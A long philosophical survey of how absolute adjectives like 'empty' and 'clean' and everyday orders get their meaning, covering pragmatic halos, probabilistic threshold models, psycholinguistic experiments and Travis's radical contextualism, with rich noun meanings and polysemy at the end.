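Kennedy and McNally suggest that the threshold sits at the end of the scale because an end gives speakers a fixed point, so they need not work out a threshold from the context. Kennedy later turned this into a principle of *interpretive economy*, by which people should draw as much of a sentence's truth condition as they can from the conventional meanings of its words. Siu objects that the conventional meaning of "empty" supplies a scale, and the end is one point on it among many, so choosing it requires a further reason. Kennedy and McNally also concede that their rule for closed scales has exceptions and call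 the end a default, which is weaker than the fixed extension that Unger wanted.

### Halos and a nearly empty bottle

If "empty" always requires the highest degree, its defenders need to explain why people use it so freely. Most of them borrow the idea of a pragmatic halo from Lasersohn (1999), in *Pragmatic Halos*. In more formal terms, it works as follows:

1. On each occasion, an expression has its strict meaning and a halo. The halo is a set of meanings of the same type, for example a set of properties. It contains the strict meaning together with any others that differ from it only in ways that the people present can ignore.
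2. To get the halo of a sentence, combine each member of one part's halo with each member of the other's.
3. The sentence is true if its strict meaning is true. It is close enough to true if at least one member of its halo is true.

A bottle's degree of emptiness is 1 minus the fraction that is full, so a 1,000 ml bottle with 3 ml in it is empty to degree 0.997. The strict meaning of "empty" is the property of holding 0 ml. If the speakers can ignore anything up to 5 ml, the halo contains the property of holding at most n ml for every n from 0 to 5.

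"Completely empty" has the same strict meaning as "empty", because an empty bottle is already completely empty. Lasersohn treats words such as "exactly" and "perfectly" as signals of how closely the speaker means to approximate the truth, and "completely" can work the same way by shrinking the halo. The halo need not disappear, since a man who arrives at "exactly three o'clock" may still be half a second out. The table uses a tenth of the original tolerance for "completely", an assumption made for illustration.

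| Description and tolerance | 0 ml (degree 1.000) | 3 ml (degree 0.997) | 40 ml (degree 0.960) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "empty", strict meaning | true | false | false |
| "empty", 5 ml tolerance | true | false but close enough | false |
| "empty", 50 ml tolerance | true | false but close enough | false but close enough |
| "completely empty", strict meaning | true | false | false |
| "completely empty", tolerance cut from 5 ml to 0.5 ml | true | false | false |
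| "completely empty", tolerance cut from 50 ml to 5 ml | true | false but close enough | false |

Kennedy and McNally report that people see no contradiction in saying that a petrol tank is full but not yet completely full, even though the statement is contradictory if taken strictly. The view explains this because "full" has a wider halo than "completely full", and a tank that needs another half litre is inside the first halo but outside the second.

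Halos also explain why the same place can be called empty for one purpose and not for another. In Burnett's example, if only two people come to a play in a large theatre, the manager can call the theatre empty. If the same two people are still inside when the theatre is about to be fumigated, it cannot be called empty. In a theatre with a thousand seats, the difference between two people and none is small enough to ignore when describing the audience, but not when deciding whether to fumigate.

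Defenders of a fixed extension do less well with the gas bottle that a welder accepts as empty although it is full of argon, because it is far from containing nothing. The bottle in the top left of the table, which contains a litre of air, raises the same difficulty. Defenders can insist that air counts as contents, but then "empty" is true only of a vacuum. Or they can say that speakers measure emptiness with respect to drink, flammable gas or whatever else concerns them. Kennedy and McNally accept something similar for "long", which can measure distance or time depending on the context. That seems the better answer for "empty", but it gives up part of the view, because the context has to decide what the scale measures before the threshold can be set at the end of it.

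### Inferring the threshold from expectations

In 2014 Daniel Lassiter and Noah Goodman proposed that no convention puts the threshold anywhere. Hearers infer it, for "empty" just as for "tall", from what they know about the things under discussion and from the assumption that the speaker is trying to be informative. In simple form, a hearer who is told that a bottle is empty reasons like this:

P(x, θ | "empty") ∝ P(x) × P(θ) × S("empty" | x, θ)

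The left side is the probability that the bottle has degree of emptiness x and that the threshold is θ, given that the speaker said "empty". The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". P(x) is how common such bottles are. P(θ) is how likely each threshold was before anyone spoke, and is usually the same for all of them. S is the probability that a sensible speaker would call such a bottle empty if that were the threshold:

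S("empty" | x, θ) ∝ exp(λ × [ln L(x | "empty", θ) − cost])

L is the probability of x for a hearer who knows the threshold and has heard the word. S rises when the word helps the hearer guess x and falls when the word takes more effort to say. λ (lambda) sets how strongly the speaker cares about these two factors.

Suppose half the bottles in a crate hold nothing, a tenth hold 3 ml, a tenth hold 40 ml and the rest are full, and the speaker can say "empty" or keep quiet. With λ at 3 and the cost at 2, the formula gives a 40% probability that "empty" means holding nothing, and 28% that it means holding at most 3 ml. In a second crate, someone has drained many bottles without drying them. Only one bottle in a thousand holds nothing, while 40% hold 3 ml, 20% hold 40 ml and the rest are full. The probability that "empty" means holding nothing drops to 4%, and "at most 3 ml" becomes the most likely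 meaning, at 59%.

On this account, a worker who calls a drained bottle from the second crate empty is probably telling the truth, not speaking loosely. The end of the scale is only one possible threshold, and hearers tend to choose a threshold at or near it when many objects lie there. Kennedy and McNally would say instead that "empty" has the same threshold for both crates and that workers tolerate more deviation from it in the second.

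### Experiments on absolute adjectives

In *Scale structure*, the psycholinguists Frazier, Clifton and Stolterfoht tested whether ordinary readers treat "clean" and "dirty" as the theory predicts. If "clean" means completely clean, "slightly clean" should sound worse than "slightly dirty". They asked 60 students to judge quickly whether sentences such as "I would say that this table is slightly clean" were acceptable, and included other adjective pairs of the same kind. The students accepted 57% of sentences with "slightly" before "clean" and similar adjectives, and 84% of those without "slightly". For "dirty" and similar adjectives, "slightly" made almost no difference (83% with it, 85% without).

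Another 48 students judged sentences in which, for example, two towels are completely dry but one is slightly wetter than the other. They accepted 32% of these sentences and 47% of the reverse kind, in which two completely wet towels differ in how dry they are. Since the students accepted fewer than half of even the second kind, the sentences were probably awkward for other reasons too.

The researchers then recorded the eye movements of 36 students to see whether the clash also affects ordinary reading, when nobody asks for a judgement. Students took about 2,680 milliseconds to read the first line of a text that began "This table is slightly clean right now", and about 2,500 when it said "slightly dirty", "completely clean" or "completely dirty". The delay occurred after they first read the phrase but before they moved on to the next line.

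In the last experiment, 48 students chose between two paraphrases of sentences like "The dishes were mostly clean". In one, "mostly" described how clean the dishes were, and in the other, it meant that most of the dishes were clean. Students chose the reading about degree 57% of the time for "clean" and similar adjectives, but only 40% of the time for "dirty" and similar adjectives. Frazier and colleagues suggest that readers can easily think of "mostly clean" as most of the way to perfectly clean, while "dirty" has no such endpoint.

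They also contrast two orders to a teenager who has just dropped a heap of clothes on the floor. "Put your dirty clothes where they belong!" can refer to the whole heap, even if some of the clothes are clean. "Put your clean clothes where they belong!" refers only to the clean ones.

Together, these results make it likely that readers associate "clean" with the end of its scale. But the students accepted more than half of the sentences like "slightly clean", so the association is not rigid. The results also do not show whether the association comes from the meaning of the word or from readers' expectations about tables and towels.

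Leffel, Xiang and Kennedy (2016), in *Imprecision is pragmatic*, tried to settle that. They note that the two accounts can assign the same meaning to a simple sentence like "The theatre is empty", so asking people whether it is true would not help. Instead, they measured how quickly people find the object a speaker means. Participants heard instructions such as "click on the straight arrow" while looking at four pictures. One was the target arrow, and another was a competitor, a different kind of object that also fitted the adjective, such as a straight line. Half of the trials also included a contrasting arrow that was plainly not straight. In earlier studies, such a contrasting object had helped people find the target sooner.

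In one experiment, the target fitted the adjective less well than the competitor did, with a slightly bent arrow as the target and a perfectly straight competitor. With absolute adjectives, the contrasting object helped people find the target, and it did so before they could have heard the noun. With relative adjectives such as "tall", it made no detectable difference. In the other experiment, the target fitted better than the competitor. The contrasting object then gave at most a weak advantage with absolute adjectives, and a clear but late one with relative adjectives.

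Leffel and colleagues reason that hearers prefer high thresholds. If people set a threshold for "straight" as they do for "tall", this preference should have drawn them to the perfectly straight competitor and cancelled the help from the contrasting arrow. It didn't, so the researchers conclude that people start from perfect straightness and then work out how much departure to tolerate, which the contrasting arrow helps them do.

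This argument depends heavily on the preference for high thresholds, which the experiments did not test separately. The samples were small, with 21 people in one analysis and 22 in the other. The statistics for the second experiment imply 26 participants, not 22. The first experiment also did not reproduce the strong, early effect that an earlier study had found for relative adjectives.

The same three researchers, joined by Weijie Xu, later reached a different conclusion. In *Pragmatic Reasoning and Semantic Convention*, Xiang, Kennedy and colleagues (2021) first asked 97 people which of several pictured objects was most likely, to find out what people expect candles, poles and so on to be like. They then asked other participants which pictures a sentence such as "The candle is tall" appropriately describes, and which candle a speaker probably saw if she reported that it was tall.

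They fed the expectations into Lassiter and Goodman's model, with λ at 3 and the cost at 2, and compared its predictions with the answers. For adjectives like "straight" and "empty", the predictions correlated at 0.94 with people's guesses about what the speaker saw, but only at 0.63 with their judgements about which pictures the word fits. For relative adjectives, the correlation with those judgements was 0.91. So the model is much better at predicting what hearers learn from "The glass is empty" than at predicting which glasses they would call empty.

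The thresholds that the researchers inferred from the judgements were of the kind that scale structure predicts, which supports Kennedy and McNally. But people also judged everyday objects differently from abstract shapes, and the researchers could explain this only by including expectations. They conclude that one process of inference could account for all the results if it uses knowledge about scales, and that the results do not require a strict meaning that hearers then relax. This is probably the best reading of the evidence so far. Hearers treat the end of the scale as special, but no one has shown that they treat everything short of it as false.

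### Two clean towels

The linguists Carmen Rotstein and Yoad Winter raised an objection with the example "Both towels are clean, but the red one is cleaner." Most people find nothing wrong with this sentence. But if "clean" requires the highest degree of cleanness, the sentence is a contradiction, because the red towel can't be cleaner than one that is already as clean as possible.

The usual reply is that the speaker uses "clean" loosely. She means that both towels are close to perfectly clean, and one can be closer than the other. The halo of "clean" contains properties that two unequally clean towels can share, so some member of the sentence's halo is true, which makes the sentence close enough to true.

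Some linguists find that the sentence sounds worse with its halves reversed, as in "The red towel is cleaner than the blue one, but both are clean." If so, Lewis's account gives the reply some support. Comparing the towels draws attention to small differences, which raises the standard, and the speaker then has trouble lowering it.

Siu answers by putting the sentence inside a belief report: "Mary believes that both towels are clean but that the red one is cleaner." This report can attribute a sensible belief to Mary in two ways.

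In his first story, Mary works for a company that counts a towel as clean once someone has boiled and disinfected it five times. She wrongly believes she has done this six times to the red towel and five times to the blue one. A colleague uses the sentence to explain to their boss why Mary told a customer that both were ready. He means clean by the company's standard, and Mary's private standard does not matter. Siu grants that halos can probably handle this case, since the colleague can set the tolerance at five washes.

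In the second story, people watching television see Mary wash a pig's face with the blue towel and save the red one for herself. They know that she loves animals and would use a towel on a pig only if she thought the towel was clean. One of them explains her behaviour with the same sentence, but this time he means clean by Mary's own standard, which he may not know.

Siu argues that halos cannot explain the pig example. The speaker has to leave the right amount of slack in "clean", because too little makes his report false and too much makes it convey less about Mary than he meant. He doesn't know Mary's standard, so he can't know how much slack to leave, yet he can plainly make the report and expect it to be true and informative. Siu concludes that a change of standard can change what a sentence with "clean" literally means. He would drop interpretive economy and let "clean" apply to anything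 close enough to the clean end of the scale, by a standard that may be the speaker's or Mary's.

Something similar happens in instructions. A hotel guest might say, "Give my mother a towel that she'll think is clean." The attendant has to meet the mother's standard, which he and the guest may not know, but he can ask her. A defender of halos could reply that the instruction should be interpreted using the mother's tolerance. But her tolerance would then determine which towels count, and the word's extension is supposed to determine that. Siu's objection doesn't refute every theory of loose talk, as he acknowledges, but it shows that loose talk is more than a speaker's private allowance for small errors.

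### Orders that nobody strictly carries out

Siu points out that, on the strict view, a simple statement like "My hands are clean" is always false, because no ordinary object is perfectly clean. Likewise, if complying with the order "Clean the kitchen" requires making the kitchen perfectly clean, no cook has ever complied with it. Few people have emptied a bin, flattened a lawn or dried a plate in the strict sense either.

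People who hold the view accept this but deny that it matters much. Paul Grice thought that conversation depends on speakers trying to say what they believe to be true. Defenders of the strict view weaken this to require only what speakers believe is close enough to true. *On the Pragmatics of Pragmatic Slack* gives the example that nobody would blame someone for saying Mary was here by three, knowing that she arrived at 3:02. Similarly, an order to empty a bottle would oblige the hearer only to come close enough. A kitchen hand who leaves 3 ml in the bottle has, strictly speaking, disobeyed, but nobody has grounds for complaint.

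Kennedy and McNally mention another solution, in which the marks on the scale are coarser or finer depending on the occasion. On a ruler marked only in half inches, a line that falls a quarter of an inch short of the end can count as reaching it. On a scale for emptiness marked every 10 ml, a bottle with 3 ml in it would likewise count as completely empty, so the kitchen hand really has carried out the order. But whether the bottle is in the extension of "empty" then depends on how finely someone chose to measure on that occasion, so the extension is no longer fixed.

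Negative orders are harder to explain as loose use. Suppose a recycling plant can ignore up to 5 ml left in a bottle, and a supervisor says, "Send back any bottle that isn't empty." Strictly, the order covers a bottle with 3 ml in it, and almost every other bottle in the plant. She means only bottles with a noticeable amount in them, so her loose meaning of "isn't empty" is more demanding than the strict one. Lasersohn's theory of halos does not predict this. "This bottle isn't empty" is strictly true of the bottle with 3 ml, so it also counts as close enough to true, but so does "This bottle is empty." A worker who relied on halos alone would have equal reason to send the bottle back and to keep it. *Pragmatic halos meet optimality theory* describes this as a well-known problem, which also affects words like "bent", and proposes to solve it by revising the theory and combining it with a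 rival one.

This is the simplest of the accounts that give "empty" an extension independent of the occasion, but an AI that applied that extension would never stop rinsing the bottle. To know when to stop, it would need the tolerance, which depends on what the bottle is for. That is one reason some safety rules state how much residue an "empty" container may hold. A cautious assistant can still use the strict meaning to decide in which direction to err. If it can't tell whether the supervisor would accept 3 ml, it can pour out another 2 ml, and the bottle will still be empty by any standard that it met before. This works only if the assistant already knows what the bottle is supposed to be empty of, as the welder's argon shows.

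## The view that no word has an extension apart from an occasion

Defenders of the strict view and relevance theorists both give "empty" a stable extension. Charles Travis thinks it has none. According to him, English speakers know what "empty" means, but its meaning does not settle which things it is true of. Only a particular use of the word, by someone for some purpose, settles that.

Ludwig Wittgenstein and John Searle had already argued for parts of this view, and some of their best-known arguments are about orders.

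### Orders to show a game, cut the grass and bring a steak

In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein imagines being told, "Show the children a game." He teaches them to gamble with dice, and the speaker objects that he didn't mean that sort of game. Wittgenstein asks whether the speaker must have thought of dice and ruled them out when he gave the order, and clearly he need not have. A speaker can honestly and correctly say "I didn't mean that" about something that never crossed his mind, so what counts as following an order is not set by a list he went through beforehand.

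The example does not show that "game" has no extension. By complaining about that *sort* of game, the speaker concedes that gambling with dice is a game. A relevance theorist can say that he narrowed the word to games suitable for children.

Wittgenstein also held that the concept of a game has blurred edges and that this is not a defect. Someone who points and says "Stand roughly there" gives a usable order without drawing a boundary. Shawver, in *Aphorism 70-75 from Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations*, compares this order to telling a caller that she will be finished about noon. Blurred edges are an example of vagueness, though, rather than modulation.

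Searle's examples of orders come closer to the stronger claim. *The limits of expressibility* (Recanati 2002) quotes a 1980 passage in which Searle imagines being told to cut the grass and stabbing it with a knife, then being told to cut the cake and running over it with a lawnmower. He has obeyed neither order, although "cut" is not ambiguous and the speaker used it literally both times. What counts as cutting depends on what people ordinarily do with grass and with cakes. If a firm sliced grass into strips to sell to customers who wanted a lawn quickly, a knife might be the right tool for cutting the grass.

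Still, "cut" may have one extension that covers all of this. Huang (2015), in *A plea for radical contextualism*, quotes a definition that Recanati later suggested, on which to cut something is roughly to make a linear separation in it with an edged tool. Sticking a knife in the lawn arguably does that, and so does driving a mower over a cake. Perhaps Searle did cut the cake, but not in the way the speaker wanted, since it would be natural to tell him, "You've cut it, but not like that!"

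His restaurant examples are even less helpful. In *Literal meaning*, Searle orders a hamburger, and in a later book he orders a steak with fried potatoes. He assumes, without saying so, that the waiter will not deliver the meal to his house, encase it in concrete or stuff it into his pockets. A waiter who brought a steak encased in concrete would not have carried out the order, but what was inside would still be a steak. So "steak" could have a fixed extension, and someone who knew that extension could still get the order badly wrong.

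### Why nobody can write down the whole background

In *Literal meaning*, Searle (1979) disputes the view, held by many philosophers, that a sentence has a literal meaning in the "null context", that is, apart from any context. He argues that the literal meaning of a large class of sentences applies only against a set of background assumptions. He later called this set *the Background* and said that it consists largely of skills and habits. When people say that the cat is on the mat, they take gravity for granted by acting in ways that depend on it, and they need not have any thoughts about it.

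An obvious response is to put the assumptions into the sentence. Searle replies that there is no definite number of them, and that each addition needs background of its own. The order to cut the grass shows how this goes:

1. "Cut the grass with the mower." The gardener could push the mower over the lawn with the engine off.
2. "Cut the grass with the mower running." He could set the blades so high that they miss most of it.
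3. "Cut all the grass to three centimetres, with the mower running." He could flatten the ornamental pampas grass in the flower bed.

Each correction brings in another word, such as "running" or "all", which he can misapply in turn.

According to Recanati, speakers can put any one assumption into words, but not all of them at once. Because they can state any one they need to, the regress is fairly harmless in practice. An employer worried about her pampas grass mentions it and then stops, because she and the gardener share the other assumptions. The regress would make an instruction fail only if it were written for a reader who shared none of its writer's assumptions.

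The regress also does not show that words lack extensions. Pampas grass is a grass, so a gardener who cuts it down has cut something that the word "grass" covers. An order can go wrong in endlessly many ways even if each of its words always applies to the same things.

### Travis's squash ball and hot oven

Travis (1996), in *Meaning's Role in Truth*, makes the stronger claim directly. He describes two remarks about a squash ball. In the first, the question is what shape squash balls take when they rebound. Pia hits a decent stroke, and as the ball rebounds Jones says, "The ball is round." He is wrong, because the ball has squashed into an ovoid. In the second, Fiona has never seen squash played, and the ball is a blur to her. She asks what shape it is, and Alf answers, "The ball is round." He is right, because a squash ball is a round sort of ball, unlike a tiny rugby ball.

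Both remarks could be about the same ball at the same moment, and "round" has its ordinary English meaning in each. So the word's meaning and the ball's state are not enough to make one remark false and the other true.

Travis concludes that the occasion on which a speaker calls the ball round, or denies that it is, determines whether the speaker is right. He rejects two other answers. One is that nothing determines this, since the ball is round on one view of roundness and not on another. But then neither Jones nor Alf could be right or wrong, and they plainly are. The other is that it depends on how the person judging the remark thinks of roundness. In that case, two people could disagree about whether Jones was right and both be correct.

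Travis uses the example of an oven at 140°C to explain what an occasion contributes. People making pizza would not count it as hot, and might reasonably draw the line at 220°C, but someone about to take out a rack with bare hands would. The purpose gives the description a use. If the oven is hot, for example, the pizza can go in. If Jones says the oven is hot and Pia puts the pizza in, she will think Jones misinformed her when she learns that the oven is at 140°C. Travis holds that a description is true on an occasion only if it has the uses it ought to have, given the purposes it ought to serve there.

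The speaker need not have these purposes in mind. Travis thinks that people normally just talk, and rely on the occasion to fix the standard, as they rely on English to fix which fish "brill" refers to. So Jones need not have been thinking of any temperature. Wittgenstein's dice fit this account, because gambling does not serve the purpose of showing the children a game, whatever the speaker had thought about. Travis points out that if a speaker announces a special standard for "hot", and we call an oven that meets it "shmot", the occasion must still settle which ovens count as shmot.

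His account works well for instructions. Suppose someone tells a cook, "Put the pizza in when the oven is hot, and don't touch the rack if the oven is hot." At 140°C, a sensible cook waits to put the pizza in but still avoids touching the rack.

But a pair of remarks like these shows that a word has no extension of its own only if the difference between them cannot be explained as loose talk or by a threshold that the word's meaning leaves to context. The squash ball and oven examples both fail this test. A defender of fixed extensions can say that Alf spoke loosely, since even at rest a squash ball is not perfectly round. Travis himself remarks that it probably has a dent where the dot is. He calls it "heroic" to conclude that nobody ever truly calls anything round, and declines to argue with people who conclude this, though Unger drew the same sort of conclusion about "flat". Kennedy and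 McNally could treat "hot" like "tall" and say that its standing meaning leaves a threshold for the context to fill in.

A better example is a list of kettles that Davies, in *Communicating by doing something else*, takes from Travis's earlier work. The question is which of them are black:

- an aluminium kettle covered in soot
- an aluminium kettle that someone has painted black
- a cast-iron kettle glowing with heat
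- a cast-iron kettle with white enamel on the inside
- a cast-iron kettle with brown grease stains on the outside.

"Scrub the kettle until it isn't black" makes sense for the sooty kettle. A shopper who asks for a black kettle might accept the painted one and refuse the sooty one, though both look black. It is hard to pick one of the five kettles as strictly black and treat the others as only close to it. They differ in which surface matters, what has coloured it, and whether its present glow counts. Some linguists give colour words a hidden slot that context fills, but one slot would not be enough here, and a defender of this view who adds another slot for each new kettle ends up agreeing with Travis about most cases.

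His most famous example, which Clapp quotes, is also about colour. A brown maple leaf painted green for a decoration counts as green when people are sorting leaves by colour, but it would be useless to a botanist who wanted green leaves for their chemistry. Vicente attributes such variation to the rich meanings of nouns like "leaf".

Travis says that most English sentences behave like "The ball is round", but he does not make a fuller case for this in the paper. Hansen notes that odd and memorable examples are central to Travis's arguments generally. These examples make it likely that many words have no extension apart from an occasion, but they do not show that every word is like this. For example, people given the instruction "Delete every line with an even number" might disagree about what counts as a line, but are unlikely to disagree about which numbers are even.

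### No concept to narrow or broaden

According to relevance theory, a cook who hears that the oven is hot starts from the concept HOT and builds HOT\* for the occasion. If Travis is right, HOT has no extension to start from, so "narrowing" and "broadening" are the wrong descriptions of what speakers do. On his view, the standing meaning of "round" does not cover any particular set of things, so Alf was not using the word for more things than that meaning covers, or Jones for fewer. The standing meaning ensured that both remarks were about shape, but it left open what counts as being round.

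Travis holds that concepts, like words, have no extension apart from an occasion. In his view, the concept of being round does not by itself settle whether Jones's ball is round. Davies points out that this view separates Travis from Sperber and Wilson, and from Recanati, who believe in mental items that settle what they are true of. *The Work of Charles Travis a Contemporary Overview* (2018) also explains that much the same issues arise for thought as for language.

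Recanati rejects this view for thought. He argues that "cut the grass" expresses one order if "cut" means slicing and another if it means mowing. Someone who knows which the speaker meant knows what would count as obeying, and a further change of background cannot alter that without changing the order.

The disagreement matters for standing instructions, such as the head chef's order to bring back anything raw, which left it unclear whether the order applied to the warm but pink steak. If Recanati is right, the chef's thought may already cover the steak, and the waiter has to find out what she thought. If Travis is right, her thought may have left the question open, just as the word "raw" did, and she might have to think about it herself.

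Huang has a different argument against a stable starting point. If hearers adjust a word's literal interpretation, the word must have one literal interpretation to adjust, and Huang thinks many words don't. Huang's example follows a woman called Emma over five years of her career. Her father calls her a lawyer when she has learnt enough to give sound legal advice, her boss when she is drafting documents for his firm, and her mother when she qualifies as a barrister. A law dictionary's senses of "lawyer" include being learned in the law, practising it, and being an attorney, counsel or solicitor, and none is marked as basic.

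These uses of "lawyer" are not separate meanings like those of "bank", because "There are three lawyers in the family" can cover a law graduate, an intern and a solicitor at once. A single, more abstract meaning does not account for them either. "Someone connected with the law" would include a first-year law student, whom only her college tutors call a lawyer, and even Huang thinks that use deviates from the literal one. "Someone with the required legal training" does not specify what training is required, and that depends on the occasion.

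On this view, a hearer told to "find a lawyer to check the contract" has no single literal meaning to start from. A relevance theorist could reply that the hearer picks one of several literal meanings and adjusts it if necessary. Huang answers that nobody can say where the literal uses stop, because we can imagine a series of people who each know slightly more law than the last. That is true, but hearers could both pick literal meanings and adjust them without a sharp line between the two.

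Huang's argument shows that "lawyer" has no single privileged extension, but not that it has no extension at all, since each of its dictionary senses might have its own. Huang also allows that some words, including "raw", have a basic meaning, so the argument doesn't affect the relevance theorist's steak example.

### Katz's defence of context-free meaning

The philosopher Jerrold Katz defended the null context that Searle rejects. As Recanati explains, Katz held that another sentence can always express, without help from context, what a speaker means by a sentence on an occasion, so context only lets people be brief. A speaker who says "Thank God, he's gone" could have said that the man who had just asked the stupid question about the mental and the physical had, thank God, left the room. Katz could likewise say that "Cut the grass" is short for a fully explicit order.

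Katz's longer sentence still depends on context, though, because a hearer must know when and where the speaker said it to understand "just" and "the room". Recanati answers Katz with Arthur Prior's 1959 argument that "Thank goodness that's over" expresses something that no sentence with a date in place of the tense can express. A student who is relieved that her exam is over is not relieved that it ends on 3 June, which she knew all along. If Searle is right about the regress, the longer order to cut the grass would need background too.

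Katz is right that sentences have meanings that stay the same from one occasion to the next. Anyone who knows English understands "Cut the grass" on an unsigned scrap of paper, at least well enough to translate it. But this does not refute Travis, who accepts it and deliberately holds the meaning constant in his examples. Katz would also have to show that the constant meaning of "round" determines whether the squash ball is round as it rebounds.

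### Whether people could still communicate

In 2005 the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Ernie Lepore argued that if what people say depended on so many features of the occasion, it would be a miracle if anyone understood them. In Davies's summary, they list features that might affect what someone says with "Philosophy is fun", and claim that a hearer would have to know them all. Davies replies that a feature that matters on some occasions may not matter on the one in question. Similarly, someone making pizza has to know what the oven is for, but can ignore most other facts about the kitchen.

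A more basic version of the objection, which does not depend on any list, is that people could communicate only if each word had a constant meaning, as "I" does, that determines what the word contributes in any context. David Kaplan, a philosopher who studied indexicals, held this view. The philosopher Jason Stanley similarly objected that if Travis were right, people could not coordinate their actions through language as well as they do.

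Davies answers this by comparing words to the rudder of a boat. If Sam is sailing to the Isle of Wight, the wind and currents determine how he ought to move the rudder. This doesn't depend on any agreement among sailors, and an onlooker who knows Sam's destination and the conditions can work it out. In the same way, a hearer who knows what a speaker is trying to do can work out how the speaker ought to be using his words, and assume that he is using them that way. Davies borrows an example from the philosopher Gareth Evans, in which a student reads out an essay on car engines and says that a spark is produced in the carburettor. A classmate who knows what the student should be saying at that point says, "He means the cylinder."

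This works only if the speaker's aims and circumstances leave just one sensible way to take the word. Davies calls such circumstances *dense* and says that finding out how common they are takes empirical research. He suspects that his opponents overlook them because they imagine speakers who want only to get a thought across. Most people who give orders want something done, so orders should often be dense. Printed labels are less so. Someone who reads "Keep in a cool place" on a jar may not know whether the maker was worried about melting or mould.

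Davies therefore shows that communication without fixed extensions is possible, which is enough to answer the objection. His argument doesn't settle whether people usually communicate this way. Language models, which learn words from their uses, may offer another answer to the objection.

Davies's account also has an awkward consequence for orders. He accepts that all the speakers of a language could be mistaken about what a word applies to on an occasion, because they could all be mistaken about what would serve their ends. Suppose a fire officer says "Store only empty drums near the forge", and nobody on the site, including the officer, knows that drained petrol drums hold vapour. A worker puts a drained drum beside the forge. Judged by the order's purpose, the drum is not empty, so he has disobeyed, but most people would probably say that he obeyed a bad order. Anyone who ties the meaning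 of an instruction this closely to its purpose needs another way to distinguish disobeying it from obeying it with bad results.

### Learning words and understanding new sentences

Kaplan also asked how people could learn a language if its words lacked the kind of constant meanings he proposed. Recanati sketches an answer with a learner called Tom. Tom hears people apply a word in one situation and tries it in others that seem similar. When he picks the wrong similarity, they correct him. He ends up with a collection of situations to which everyone agrees the word applies, rather than a list of conditions for applying it. He then applies the word to a new situation if it resembles the old ones in the respects that matter at the time.

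Those respects can change with the alternatives, as the psychologist Amos Tversky found for judgements of similarity. When people compare Austria, Sweden, Hungary and Poland, they judge Austria to be more like Sweden than like Hungary, because Hungary and Poland form an obvious pair. If Norway replaces Poland, Sweden and Norway form the pair, and Austria seems more like Hungary. Similarly, a bottle with three drops in it might count as empty if the rest of the crate is full, but not if the other bottles are dry and sterile.

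Recanati also uses this to explain the Background. Tom learnt the word "on" only in situations with gravity, so he never needed a condition about gravity. If he sees a cat drifting against a mat in a spacecraft, he may not know whether to call it "on" the mat.

This is only a sketch, and Recanati offers no evidence from people learning words. He also leaves "the respects that matter" largely unexplained, much as Lewis did with standards of precision. But the sketch shows that someone could learn a word without learning its extension. Tom's collection is not itself an extension. He may have learnt "hot" partly from people who kept their hands out of an oven at 140°C, but an oven at that temperature is not hot when he bakes a pizza.

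Travis's view must also account for how people understand sentences they have never heard before. The usual explanation is that they combine the meanings of the words by rule. Davies thinks Travis can keep the rules. A clean green bottle is a bottle that is both clean and green, whatever counts as clean on the occasion. Linguists who study how meanings combine mostly do not address what counts as clean, so their work does not conflict with Travis's view.

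But the hearer cannot always work out from the occasion what each word contributes before she combines them. In "Cut the grass" and "Cut the cake", she has to know what she is cutting before she knows what cutting it involves. Recanati's account allows for this, because the hearer compares the whole situation with ones she remembers. Someone who has never handled tofu can obey "Cut the tofu" by slicing it like cheese. Searle observes that he would not know what to do if told to cut the sand, although he knows both words. A defender of fixed extensions could answer that the order is clear but hard to carry out, since sand closes up behind the blade. Yet someone who drew a knife through a sandpit could only guess that he had done what he was told.

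## The view that word meanings are structured and context selects within them

People told to cut the grass fetch a mower, and people told to cut the cake fetch a knife. Travis would say the occasion determines what counts as cutting. Other philosophers and linguists think hearers already have much of the answer in memory, because what they know about grass and cakes is part of what "grass" and "cake" mean. The encoded concepts in Carston's 2010 account had no parts, so hearers had to build whatever else they needed, but if meanings do have parts, hearers can often select one instead.

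### How polysemy differs from its neighbours

In polysemy, the related senses of a word are all established in the language. "Chicken" can refer to a bird or to its meat, and "glass" to a material or to something people drink from. Liu (2025), in *Polysemy and Philosophy*, distinguishes polysemy from three other things.

In *homonymy*, unrelated meanings happen to share a form, as with the bank of a river and the bank that lends money. Homonymy is hard to distinguish from polysemy, in which the meanings are related, because speakers disagree about which meanings are related, and senses that no speaker would connect may be related historically. Some researchers therefore test whether people store the senses in one entry in memory or in several. By that test, many words that linguists traditionally call polysemous would count as homonyms.

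Polysemy also differs from the context-sensitivity of indexicals like "today". Speakers need only one rule for "today", but they have to learn the senses of "chicken". The rest of the sentence often selects among them, so "chicken" means the bird in "Feed the chicken" and the meat in "Fry the chicken".

Polysemy differs from the use of a word for an ad hoc concept. Liu imagines saying "John is a gibbon" while watching a friend swing along the monkey bars. She broadens "gibbon" to cover agile people, but the word has no such established sense. The difference may be only one of degree. According to Liu, Carston argued in 2021 that ad hoc concepts often give rise to polysemy. Hearers have to infer what a new use means, but if enough speakers repeat it, it becomes a convention that others can learn. This is how "crusader" came to mean any vigorous campaigner.

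Some polysemy follows regular patterns. English speakers use the names of many animals for their meat, so a diner who sees "ostrich" on a menu for the first time knows that it means the meat. Metaphors produce less regular senses. A person and a parking permit can both "expire", but nobody could predict from this which other words for dying apply to permits.

### Rich nouns and thin verbs

In *What words mean and express*, Vicente, a philosopher at the University of the Basque Country, argues that nouns for kinds of things have rich meanings. He takes the meaning of such a noun to be the whole package of information that the word regularly brings to mind. For "school", he sketches an entry roughly like this:

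- **Kind:** a social institution
- **Purpose:** educating and socialising young people
- **Process:** some years of education
- **Occupants:** pupils and teachers
- **Physical form:** a building
- **Organisation:** a head and staff
- **Representatives:** for example, a football team

Different instructions select different parts of the meaning of "school". "Paint the school" refers to the building, "Phone the school" refers to the staff, and "Finish school before you join the army" refers to the years of education. The purpose of a school explains why the other parts are there, but the entry is not a definition, since a school could have no football team, or even lose its building, and still be a school.

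The main alternative is that "school" has a thin, abstract meaning, which hearers fill in on each occasion. Vicente doubts that any thin meaning covers both a building and an institution. A defender of thin meanings could say that people easily move from one sense to another because schools and their buildings are closely linked in memory. But then the links explain the flexibility without the thin meaning.

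Rich entries also seem to explain sentences that use two senses at once, such as "The book is interesting but weighs two kilos." According to Vicente, thinking of either sense activates the other, so both remain available. Liu objects that this explanation would also allow sentences that sound odd. "The school caught fire when celebrating students' graduation" sounds acceptable, but "The school caught fire when visiting the museum" sounds odd, even though both use "school" for the building and the people in it.

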